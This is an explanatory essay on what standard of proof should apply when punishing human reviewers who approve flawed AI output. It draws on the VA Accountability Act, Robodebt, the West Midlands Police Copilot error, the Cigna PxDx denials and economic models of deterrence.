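The U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans, has tried a lower standard of proof. Congress passed the VA Accountability and Whistleblower Protection Act in 2017, after some employees had covered up long delays in medical care, according to the National Guard association NGAUS. Before the Act, when dismissed employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the VA had to prove misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence. The Act added section 714 to title 38, which required the Board to uphold removals supported by substantial evidence. It also sped up appeals and barred the Board from reducing the penalty.

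The VA went further than the Act. In June 2017 it issued guidance making substantial evidence the standard for its own managers when they decided whether an employee had committed misconduct. One manager applied that standard when she removed Ariel Rodriguez, a supervisor in the patient advocate's office at a VA facility in Florida. She found that he had shouted and sworn at a patient, tried to influence a subordinate's witness statement, and not been candid about the incident.

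In *Rodriguez v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2021), Judge William Bryson of the Federal Circuit held that the VA must find misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence, and that the substantial evidence standard applies only to the Board's review. The VA had argued that substantial evidence was enough for its own decisions too. Under that reading, a manager who did not believe a charge would have had to uphold it if a reasonable person could believe it. The government replied that no manager would realistically punish someone over a charge the manager did not believe. Bryson answered that if the two standards made no difference in practice, the government had no reason to object to the higher one.

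The result is close to *Burchell*, since the employer has to believe the charge but the body hearing the appeal does not have to. Suppose a VA claims examiner had approved the faulty draft (section 714 doesn't cover most VA doctors). A manager who was 40 percent sure that the examiner never opened the file could have removed him under the 2017 guidance but not after *Rodriguez*. A manager who was 60 percent sure could remove him under either rule, and the Board might have to uphold the removal even if the Board itself was only 40 percent sure.

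It is hard to tell whether the lower standard led to more dismissals. Federal News Network's *Employment attorneys see more proposed firings, fewer settlements under VA Accountability Act* reports that the VA fired 2,537 people in President Trump's first full year, about 500 more than in 2016. But the Act was in force for only about half that year, and a new administration might have dismissed more people anyway. Of the 1,737 people fired between the Act's signing and the VA's count in early 2018, 691 were on probation and would have had few appeal rights even under the old rules. In July 2018 the acting secretary, Peter O'Rourke, told Congress that removals had not changed significantly from year to year.

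Most of the people the VA disciplined were not managers. In the Act's first year, the six lowest grades on the main federal pay scale accounted for 36.8 percent of disciplinary actions and senior executives for 0.1 percent, according to Federal News Network's *VA insists it’s not using the accountability act to target low-ranking employees*. The VA has few senior executives, and it said that jobs such as housekeeping always have high turnover. Still, if the Act was meant to punish managers who had hidden delays, these figures don't suggest that it worked.

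Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after comparison of the VA's performance that isolates the effect of the Act's standard of proof. The committee's chairman, Phil Roe, said at the hearing that the number of disciplinary actions could not measure success, and that one employee too frightened to report wrongdoing would be a failure. GAO's *Department of Veterans Affairs* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, found that VA whistleblowers were ten times more likely than their peers to be disciplined within a year of reporting misconduct. Most of the report's data came from before the Act, so the new standard did not cause the problem, but a lower standard also makes retaliation easier to defend. A reviewer who complains that an AI system makes too many mistakes could face the same risk of retaliation.

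The VA stopped using section 714 in April 2023. The month before, its secretary, Denis McDonough, had said the Act was mostly "getting us in front of federal judges". Part of the trouble was the standard of proof, but the VA had also failed to bargain with the employees' union, AFGE, over how to apply the law. U.S. Medicine reports that the department has paid $134 million to 1,700 people fired under the Act, or about $79,000 each.

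After returning to office in 2025, President Trump ordered the VA to revive the power, and the department told AFGE that it would. *Rodriguez* still limits how managers can use it. Republicans in Congress want to strengthen the Act, and the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee argues in a summary that the courts and the Board "defied Congressional intent". The Republicans' bill would ensure that VA decisions supported by substantial evidence survive an appeal. At a House Veterans' Affairs Committee hearing in February 2025, the senior Democrat, Mark Takano, objected to making dismissals easier when he believed the department was already firing people illegally. The House version was in committee at its last recorded action in December 2025, according to BillTrack50's *Restore VA Accountability Act of 2025* (2025).

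### Australia's Robodebt inquiry

Robodebt was an unlawful Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients from July 2015 to November 2019. It averaged a person's yearly income from tax records over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. If the figures differed, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The calculation was simple arithmetic and involved no AI. The officials the government later investigated had designed and run the scheme, so they were more like managers who approve an AI system than reviewers who check its output case by case.

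The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) describes the inquiry into 16 officials. The investigators used the balance of probabilities and followed *Briginshaw*, so they gave weight to the seriousness of each allegation. The fault standard was much less demanding. Officials could breach the code of conduct without intending to, and a genuine belief that they had acted properly was no defence. Intention could affect the penalty.

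The investigators found that 12 of the 16 had breached the code a total of 97 times. Of those breaches, 42 were failures of care and diligence, 38 were failures to uphold the public service's values or reputation, 10 concerned honesty and integrity, and 7 involved false or misleading information. The total overstates the number of separate failures, because one act could breach several parts of the code.

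The findings against Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible for the scheme until 2017, show how much the fault standard mattered. In a statement on the inquiry, the Australian Public Service Commission listed 12 breaches arising from six failures. For example, she had not made sure that the department sought legal advice, and she had restarted income averaging when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts might be wrong. Under that wording, the investigators did not have to decide what she actually knew. They did not uphold the allegations that she had misled Cabinet or ordered staff to stop preparing legal advice.

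Several senior officials said they had been too busy to notice the risks, and one had received an average of 4,000 emails a month. The taskforce agreed that nobody could absorb that much, but thought senior people could make time for careful work by delegating and setting priorities. The insurer's doctor has no such control over her workload, so the criticism applies more to whoever set her target of 200 files than to her.

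The government had no power to punish people who had already resigned or retired, even though some would probably have faced dismissal if they had stayed. Former officials only had to disclose their breaches, if asked, when they applied for public service work in the next five years. For people still in the public service, the recommended penalties were demotion for two, a pay cut for one, fines for three and reprimands for five, with some people receiving more than one. One of them retired before the penalty took effect.

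Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) later investigated six people over the scheme. It found that Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading other officials, in Wilson's case the government ombudsman. According to Information Age, it cleared the other four, including Campbell. Her conduct breached a code that covered carelessness, but it was not corrupt.

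The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators had obtained key admissions, but these were not admissible in a criminal trial. As with Jisuh Lee in Ontario, the body with the lower standard of proof also had better access to the evidence.

### Jobs lost over unchecked AI output

Craig Guildford, the former chief constable of West Midlands Police in England, is the most prominent official to leave a post after an AI error. In October 2025 his force briefed a local safety group on a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv, and the group barred the Israeli club's supporters. A police watchdog later found eight inaccuracies in the force's advice (Al-Monitor, 2026), including a reference to a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. Guildford told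 MPs that the error came from a Google search and that the force had not used AI, then admitted in a letter that Microsoft Copilot had produced it.

The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said that she had lost confidence in Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police. According to John Fox, a lecturer in police studies, she had no power to dismiss him but promised to introduce one. The local police and crime commissioner had promised a formal review of the evidence, but Police Professional's *West Midlands Police chief constable retires* reports that Guildford retired before it took place. He left under political pressure, which does not have to meet any standard of proof, and no disciplinary panel had found that he did anything wrong.

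In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) announced that it was investigating Guildford, along with a senior officer and a staff member, for possible gross misconduct. It was also investigating two other officers for possible lesser misconduct. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefing. The senior officer allegedly failed to make sure the briefing was accurate, and Guildford may have failed to scrutinise it properly. The IOPC stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow.

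If Guildford's case reaches a panel, the panel will decide it on the balance of probabilities. His retirement protects him less than it would have protected an Australian official, because a panel can still find that a former officer would have been dismissed, and police forces then cannot employ that person.

Private employers have acted faster. In 2025 the American law firm Goldberg Segalla dismissed a partner who had used ChatGPT on a motion for the Chicago Housing Authority. The motion cited a case that does not exist, and she admitted she had not checked it. Three colleagues had also reviewed the draft without noticing the error. The firm already had a ban on AI, so it could dismiss her for using ChatGPT and did not have to decide how careful her review should have been.

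Also in 2025, the syndication company King Features dropped a freelance writer after his summer reading list in the *Chicago Sun-Times* recommended several books that do not exist. He admitted using AI and not checking the results. The company said he had violated its policy by using AI without disclosing it. In both cases the person's admission settled the facts, and the employer could act on a breach of its AI rule, which was a simpler ground than a failure to check.

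## Proving that a reviewer did not review

An invented case proves that the lawyer who cited it did not read it, but most AI errors are much weaker evidence that a reviewer did not review. When an AI system misreads a scan or wrongly refuses a disability benefit, a reviewer who studied the file may have made the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions it is difficult or impossible to say what the right answer was.

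A missed error is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping when careful reviewers rarely miss that kind of error. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI system produces 1,000 flawed drafts, and reviewers approve 200 without looking and check the other 800 carefully. If the flaw is a made-up court case, careful reviewers might miss it in 1 percent of the drafts they check, or 8. Reviewers then approve 208 flawed drafts in total, and the chance that any one of them was rubber-stamped is 96 percent. If the flaw is a faint shadow on a scan, and careful reviewers miss it 70 percent of the time, they approve 560 of the drafts they check, and the chance falls to 26 percent. An accuser whose only evidence was the missed shadow would lose even on a preponderance of the evidence.

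### What software logs can show

The time recorded for a file can show that the reviewer could not have read it in that time, since nobody reads 30 pages in two seconds. A longer time proves less, because a reviewer who knows that her employer tracks it can open a file and leave her desk. A short time can also make a careful reviewer look careless if she read the file in the morning, asked a colleague about it, and came back in the afternoon only to approve it. If she approves files in batches, the time per file is only an average for the batch.

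A record of which documents the insurer's doctor opened is more specific. If she never opened the hospital letter, she probably didn't read it, unless the software also displayed it elsewhere. But she can click through every attachment without reading any, and she can look straight at something without noticing it. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and hid a picture of a gorilla in one scan. Twenty radiologists failed to report it, and eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

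How often a reviewer overrules the AI is useful evidence only over long periods. Suppose 2 percent of drafts are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 30 percent of those. With 200 drafts a day, she would overrule the AI about once a day, but on roughly 30 percent of days she would find no errors. Over a month of 4,000 drafts, she should overrule it about 24 times, so a record of none would be hard to explain. A reviewer who did not read the drafts could avoid suspicion by rejecting a few at random. The calculation also requires the AI's error rate, which an employer may not know if it relies on the same reviewers to find the errors.

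### Planted errors

Airports deal with that problem using software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. An insurer could similarly plant flawed drafts among the ones its reviewers check, as long as it withdrew them before they reached patients. It would then know which mistakes each reviewer should have found, and how often her most careful colleagues miss the same kind.

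A few planted errors prove little about one reviewer. A careful reviewer who catches 70 percent of them would miss at least half about 15 percent of the time in a set of ten, but well below 1 percent of the time in a set of 50. Reviewers can also game the test by warning each other or learning what the planted drafts look like, and someone who gets good at spotting those drafts may still miss real errors of a different kind.

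Planting many errors also changes how people search. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into a hospital's normal workload, in which cancer is rare. Readers missed 30 percent of the cancers. When readers saw the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent. An employer that often plants errors may therefore overestimate how well its reviewers do on ordinary days, although the planted errors may also make them more alert.

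### The reviewer's own account

Admissions settled the facts in most of the lawyers' cases. Without an admission, a reviewer's account is often poor evidence for either side. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit inferred that a lawyer who described no checks had made none, but she was answering questions about a single brief. A doctor's failure to describe checks on a file is much weaker evidence if the doctor approves 200 files a day.

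Notes written at the time are better evidence, though a reviewer can paste in a standard sentence or ask an AI system to write them. The most convincing notes mention something that is in the file but not in the draft.

### An approval that took two seconds

Suppose the log shows that the doctor approved the refusal two seconds after the draft appeared on her screen. The probability that she was careless depends on three numbers, all of which are assumed here.

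- **Base rate:** 25 percent of missed errors like this one come from careless approvals, close to the figure for the shadow on the scan.
- **Speed when careless:** 50 percent of careless approvals take two seconds or less.
- **Speed when careful:** 1 percent of careful approvals do, usually because the reviewer had already read the file.

Out of 2,000 missed errors, 500 would come from careless approvals, 250 of them made this fast. The other 1,500 would come from careful approvals, 15 of them made this fast. The probability that the doctor was careless is therefore 250 out of 265, or 94 percent. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem. Such speed is 50 times as common in careless approvals as in careful ones, so it multiplies the odds of carelessness by 50, from 1:3 to about 17:1.

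The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The last column of the table uses the judges' average figures of 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence and 90 percent for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

| Base rate of carelessness | Careful approvals this fast | Probability she was careless | Highest standard met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 94% | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| 25% | 5% | 77% | Clear and convincing evidence |
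| 5% | 1% | 72% | Preponderance of the evidence |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | None of the three |

A two-second approval can therefore meet the criminal standard of proof or fall short of even the civil one, depending on numbers that few employers have measured. An employer could estimate how often careful approvals are this fast by timing reviewers who are good at catching planted errors.

An accuser also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Once the accuser has shown that the doctor approved in two seconds, showing that she never opened the hospital letter adds little, because almost anyone who approves that fast leaves the attachments closed.

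### Cigna's 1.2-second average

The best-known real figure for review time comes from ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, which reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the more than 300,000 payment requests they denied over two months. The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses that Cigna thinks justify it. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patients' records, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

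Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to decide whether some services were medically necessary.

If the average is right, it limits how many denials could have been properly reviewed. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took 100 hours in total, which is enough time to spend a minute on 6,000 of them, or 2 percent. If a proper review takes at least a minute, at least 98 percent of the denials did not get one.

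The average is less informative about individual doctors. A doctor who handled only 1,000 of the denials could have spent a minute on each without raising the company's average much. But ProPublica reported that one medical director denied 121,000. Even if she had used all 100 hours herself, she would have averaged less than three seconds per denial, and she could have spent a minute on at most 5 percent of them.

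Whether a particular patient's claim was in the group is a separate question. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that three of the six named plaintiffs had never been through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter, and that there were no such letters for these three. They offered no contrary evidence, so they could not pursue the legal claims that depended on PxDx.

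For the others, Drozd accepted the 1.2-second figure as true, as judges must at that stage, and reasoned that doctors working at that speed could not be overseeing the algorithm. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

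No court has yet decided whether the figure is accurate. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, after Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The trial date was 30 November 2027.

The patients may not need the average. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's creation, told ProPublica that PxDx denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse". If the process never involved opening a file, the patients only have to prove that their claims went through it. However, this is mainly evidence against the company, which designed the process and is the defendant. To punish one of the doctors, a licensing body would also have to show that she was at fault for approving denials this way.

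### The gatecrasher paradox

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a statistic can prove a single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes the standard example, which L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. Each spectator is 50.1 percent likely to be a gatecrasher, so the organisers could apparently sue any of them and win on a preponderance of the evidence. They could even win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid. Most people think the organisers should lose, but it is hard to explain why if the standard requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

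The insurer's doctor would face the same problem if a panel inferred from an average alone that she did not read one patient's file.

Some replies hold that a court should be suspicious when the accuser could have produced better evidence and didn't. This works well for reviewers, because an employer that offers only an average often has the individual log too. It works less well in the rodeo case, where no better evidence exists. Other replies point out that each person belongs to many groups with different statistics. The doctor's average may be two minutes overall but ten minutes for refusals of blood thinners, and the accuser has to justify using one figure rather than the other.

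Another group of replies concerns the connection between the evidence and the event. Thomson (1986) argued that evidence about an individual should have the right causal link to the fact in dispute. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, start from sensitivity, meaning that the court would have believed something different if the truth had been different. They compare a witness who is 70 percent reliable with figures showing that one company owns 70 percent of the buses in town. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have said so, but the ownership figures would have been the same. Likewise, if the doctor had read this one file carefully, her yearly average would barely have changed, but the log entry for the file would probably have been different. On this view the two-second record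 is better evidence, even though interpreting it requires statistics about other approvals.

Enoch and his co-authors then argue that courts should care about incentives, not sensitivity for its own sake. A person who will lose whatever she does has no reason to behave well. This is a strong objection to punishing a doctor for her company's average, which she cannot change much, but a weaker one to punishing her for her own average, which she can raise by reading more files. *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law* argues that incentives sometimes favour basing liability on statistics. Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox* (2020), notes that defendants can also respond by collecting proof of their innocence, as a bus company could by tracking its buses. A reviewer could do this by keeping better notes.

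Some scholars doubt that there is a puzzle. Smiciklas argues that American law does not generally bar statistical proof, and that reliable statistics alone can support a verdict. Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, objects that in real cases nobody starts with a defendant and then looks for something he might have done. A disciplinary case against a reviewer usually starts with a particular flawed approval, so the panel has at least that evidence about her.

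Courts have relied on statistics where victims could hardly win otherwise. Ross gives the examples of British workers exposed to asbestos by several employers and American patients who could not tell which company had made a harmful drug. But those cases were about who should pay compensation, so they are weak support for suspending someone's licence.

### Hindsight bias

The people judging the evidence already know that something went wrong, so they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 percent said it should. They told another group that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, and 57 percent found the city negligent. Instructions warning people about hindsight made little difference.

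Knowing how badly a patient was hurt also affects how experts judge the care. In a 1991 study, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which patients had been injured, varying only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. A medical board that knows the insurer's patient had a stroke is therefore likely to judge the doctor more harshly than one that knows only that she overlooked a letter.

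A fairer test would be to give ten other reviewers the same draft and file as part of their ordinary work, without telling them about the stroke. If seven of them also approved the refusal, the board would have little reason to infer carelessness from the error. The test is less useful if all ten approve drafts without checking them, so the board would also need to know how those reviewers worked.

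### Why careful reviewers miss errors

The mammogram readers missed more cancers when cancer was rare, and reviewers of AI output face the same difficulty. As the system improves, they see fewer errors and probably become worse at noticing the ones that remain. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen within one document. In the paper's model, an AI system drafting a legal brief starts with sound analysis and then switches to inventing cases, so a lawyer who checks the first few paragraphs relaxes just before the fabrication starts. The model is drastically simplified and the researchers chose its numbers, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common it is.

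Automation bias makes the problem worse, because the AI's answer influences what the reviewer thinks she sees. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers classified 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46 percent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced readers, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

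Training does not seem to remove the effect. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. Doctors who received only correct advice scored about 85 percent, while those who received deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 percent.

These results help a reviewer accused of negligence, because they suggest that many competent people would have made the same mistake. A court can still decide that the whole profession has been too trusting. The results do not excuse a doctor who approved a file without reading it, because that doctor was not misled by the AI's reading of it. But this is hard for the accuser to prove, because a doctor who was misled and a doctor who never read the file leave behind the same approved draft.

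Workload can make proper review impossible. In a later article republished by the doctors' group PNHP, ProPublica reported that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve expensive treatment in advance. Day, a former medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do the cases in that time, "Not if you want to do a good job".

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to separate the reviewer's failings from her employer's. They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she meets four conditions, which apply to the insurer's doctor as follows:

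- **Causal power:** she can actually stop a wrong refusal, and her objections have some effect.
- **Epistemic access:** she can see the hospital letter and knows enough to understand why it matters.
- **Self-control:** she is free to act on her judgement and able to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues note that some monitoring work is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to prevent harm and is not just trying to finish the queue.

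They argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result. So the doctor may not be to blame if the employer's software hid the letter or the employer's targets left her no time to open it, even when the log proves beyond doubt that she did not read it.

That defence has limits. A reviewer who cannot do the job properly may still be able to refuse to sign, complain to a regulator or tell her employer that the targets are impossible. A doctor who knowingly signs thousands of denials a month without seeing any patient records is arguably responsible for agreeing to work that way. An accuser would have to prove what she knew about the process and what happened to people who objected, and a record of her clicks will not show either.

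## How the threshold changes a reviewer's choices

After a panel has studied the logs, the notes and the doctor's own account, it will usually still be unsure whether she was careless. The standard of proof determines how unsure it can be and still punish her. The standard also affects reviewers who never come before the panel, because they can see what happened to her and decide whether to read their own files more closely, approve drafts unread, or stop using AI.

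### Weighing one mistake against the other

Call the cost of a wrongful sanction W and the cost of a missed failure M, and let p be the panel's probability that the doctor was at fault. If the panel sanctions her, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If it lets her go, the expected cost is p × M. Sanctioning her is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to:

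p > W / (W + M)

If sanctioning a careful reviewer is as bad as letting a careless one go, the threshold is 50 percent. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 75 percent, and if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent. These figures are close to the averages that judges gave for the three main American standards. Requiring clear and convincing evidence therefore implies that sanctioning one careful reviewer is about as bad as letting three careless ones go.

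The threshold depends only on the ratio of W to M. Courts often justify a higher standard by pointing to how much the accused could lose, but if the missed failures are also more serious, both W and M rise and the threshold may not move. Kaplow (2012) criticizes the reasoning in *Winship* on this ground in *Burden of Proof*. A doctor's career and the health of her future patients both matter a great deal, so to support a higher standard, her lawyer has to show that the harm to her career outweighs the harm to those patients.

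John Kaplan and Alan Cullison proposed a rule of this kind for criminal trials, and Harlan cited Kaplan in *Winship*. Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) illustrated it with a juror who scores the four possible outcomes. The juror gives 1 to convicting a guilty person, 2/3 to acquitting an innocent one, 1/2 to acquitting a guilty one, and 0 to convicting an innocent one. W is 2/3 and M is 1/2, so the juror should convict if the probability of guilt is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. The scores look fairly reasonable, but few people would accept that threshold in a criminal court.

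### Tribe's objections

Tribe thought the rule had a deeper problem than its uncomfortable answer, because the cost of a mistake depends on how it came about. A wrongful conviction is worse, he argued, if the jury knew it was taking a large risk. W would then depend on p, so there might be no single threshold. But if doubt only makes wrongful sanctions worse, there is still a single threshold, and it is higher.

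Tribe also worried that a juror may hope the accused is guilty, since otherwise the real criminal is still free, and that this hope can affect both how the juror reads the evidence and how much proof the juror requires. A medical board that has just heard from the stroke patient's family would face a similar temptation. Tribe's remedy was for lawmakers to set the standard for all cases in advance, and most licensing bodies already work under a fixed standard.

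Another objection, from Tribe, is that a jury that convicts while admitting to a one-in-twenty chance of innocence tells the public that it is willing to sacrifice the defendant. He limited this argument to criminal trials, perhaps only serious ones. It has little force against a regulator that uses the balance of probabilities, because that regulator has already admitted that it will sometimes be wrong.

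Tribe's best objection is that the rule leaves out how many innocent people come to trial and how a different standard would change the number of offences. A lawmaker would most want to know these facts, but a juror comparing the four outcomes of one trial never has to ask about them. Tribe suggested that a lawmaker should instead look at the percentages of guilty and innocent defendants convicted under each possible set of rules. The lawmaker might, for example, let wrongful convictions rise from 1 to 1.5 percent of innocent defendants to convict 65 percent of the guilty instead of 60.

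The error-cost rule still has defenders. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2020) proposes defining reasonable doubt as the standard that minimises the expected social cost of false convictions and false acquittals.

### Kaplow on deterrence and chilling

Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, built his account on the question Tribe said was missing, which is how a court's standard of proof affects what other people do next. Lowering the standard raises the expected punishment for people who do harm, which deters some of them. It also raises the expected punishment for people whose harmless conduct looks similar, and some of them give up something useful, an effect Kaplow calls chilling.

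Suppose, using Kaplow's figures, that a slightly lower standard of proof raises the expected sanction for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act. If each act does 300 of harm, society gains about 195 per deterred act, which is the harm avoided minus the person's lost gain of about 105. The lower standard also raises the expected sanction for a similar-looking harmless act from 10 to 12, and society loses about 11 for each harmless act that people abandon as a result. The lower standard is therefore worthwhile unless it deters about 18 or more harmless acts for every harmful one.

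The best threshold depends on the size of the harm and how common chilling is, not on a fixed level of certainty such as 50, 75 or 90 percent. It could be far below a preponderance of the evidence if the harm is great and chilling is rare, or high enough to give near immunity if the harm is small and chilling is common. Kaplow compares this to medicine, where nobody would insist that a doctor be more than 50 percent sure of a disease before offering any treatment, regardless of the treatment's risks and benefits. In the earlier *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011), he found that including chilling gives very different results from models in which people choose only whether to do harm.

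Kaplow concedes that the numbers his framework requires are hard to obtain and vary by context. A licensing body, for example, would struggle to estimate how many doctors are close to giving up AI. The framework also treats the punishment of a careful reviewer as a harm to be weighed like any other, but someone who thinks that punishing the innocent is wrong in itself will want to limit it regardless of how it affects other people's conduct.

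Kaplow treats decisions about the future differently. A medical board deciding whether a doctor is safe to keep practising, rather than whether to punish her, has to compare the harm she might do with the loss of her services. This comparison is much closer to the error-cost rule. A suspension is usually meant both to punish and to prevent future harm, so neither account fully covers it.

### The gap that makes care worthwhile

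Kaplow mostly imagines one group of people who might do harm and another who might do something harmless. A reviewer can do either, since she can approve the same draft with or without checking it. If she thinks only about her own costs, she will check when:

S × (chance of punishment if careless − chance of punishment if careful) > cost of care

S is the size of the sanction. The formula depends on the gap between the two chances, so a harsh panel can be a poor deterrent. With a sanction of 100, a panel that punishes 90 percent of careless reviewers and 85 percent of careful ones makes care worth only 5 to the reviewer. A panel that punishes 30 percent and 2 percent makes it worth 28. (Most reviewers also care about patients or clients, which in effect lowers the cost of care.)

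To see how the standard of proof affects the gap, suppose that a panel reduces all its evidence about a reviewer to one score, with higher scores pointing more strongly to carelessness. Careful reviewers' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, and careless reviewers' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.5. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap a good deal. Before seeing the score, the panel considers the reviewer equally likely to be careful or careless.

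A score of 0.75, halfway between the two means, leaves the panel 50 percent sure that the reviewer was careless. To be 75 percent sure, the panel needs a score that is three times as likely to come from a careless reviewer as from a careful one, which on these curves is 1.48. In general, the cut-off is 0.75 + ln(t / (1 − t)) / 1.5, where t is the threshold. The chance that each type of reviewer is punished is the share of that type's curve above the cut-off.

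| Threshold | Careful reviewers punished | Careless reviewers punished | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 49% | 93% | 44 |
| 50% | 23% | 77% | 55 |
| 75% | 7% | 51% | 44 |
| 90% | 1.3% | 24% | 22 |
| 95% | 0.3% | 11% | 11 |

Tribe wanted lawmakers to consider choices of this kind. The gap is widest at 50 percent. A threshold of 25 percent deters no better than one of 75 percent but punishes seven times as many careful reviewers, so in this example there is no reason to set it that low. Raising the threshold above 50 percent protects careful reviewers but weakens deterrence.

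### Why "more likely than not" deters best

The peak at 50 percent does not depend on the bell curves. *Preponderance of Evidence* (Demougin and Fluet 2002, published as a journal article in 2006) showed that a preponderance standard gives people the strongest incentive to take care, provided courts also follow the usual rules excluding certain evidence.

Suppose the panel lowers the cut-off a little at a time, so that each step adds a few cases to those it punishes. A step widens the gap between the punishment rates for careless and careful reviewers if careless reviewers are more likely than careful ones to have scores in the added range. Once careful reviewers are more likely to have those scores, further steps narrow the gap. The best cut-off is therefore the score that both are equally likely to have, where a panel that began with even odds is 50 percent sure that the reviewer was careless.

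Excluding evidence matters because the panel has to begin with even odds. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, a companion paper by Demougin and Fluet (2004), uses the example of hypothetical research showing that female doctors are usually more careful than male ones. A court trying to minimize mistakes would use that fact in a negligence case, but a court trying to encourage care should ignore it, because no doctor can change it by being more careful. For the same reason, a panel should ignore how common rubber-stamping is among a doctor's colleagues, but it can count her own flawed approval as evidence, because care would have made that approval less likely.

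The companion paper also qualifies the result. If society wants to avoid mistaken verdicts for their own sake, and not only because they affect behaviour, the best standard is above 50 percent, but it falls as the harm from carelessness grows because deterrence becomes more valuable. This contrasts with Dixon's view in *Briginshaw* that graver allegations need firmer proof. The two are partly compatible, since Dixon was considering the consequences for the accused as well as the seriousness of the conduct. But when a reviewer's mistake could kill someone, the paper's reasoning favours a lower standard, while Dixon's calls for firmer proof.

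Reputation may also justify a higher standard. Deffains and Fluet (2012) found that when people worry about how a negligence finding would affect their reputation, a standard higher than preponderance of the evidence produces the most care, possibly because colleagues and clients take a finding more seriously if it required stronger proof.

Maximum deterrence is often unnecessary. If the burden of taking care is 10 and the sanction is 100, care only has to lower the reviewer's chance of being sanctioned by 10 percentage points, and even at the 95 percent threshold, care lowers it by 11. Choosing the threshold that deters most matters more when sanctions are small or care is burdensome.

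### When reviewers can avoid AI

Demougin and Fluet's model leaves out the option of giving up the activity altogether. Many professionals can simply not use AI. (The insurer's doctor cannot switch the system off, so for her it would mean finding another job.)

Suppose using AI is worth 30 to a reviewer, mostly in time saved, checking its output properly reduces that value by 10, and doing without AI is worth 0. Careful use is then worth 20 minus the expected sanction, and rubber-stamping is worth 30 minus a larger expected sanction. The table shows the value of each when the sanction is 100 and when it is 40.

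| Threshold | Careful use, S = 100 | Rubber-stamping, S = 100 | Best choice | Careful use, S = 40 | Rubber-stamping, S = 40 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −29.3 | −63.1 | Avoid AI | 0.3 | −7.2 | Careful use |
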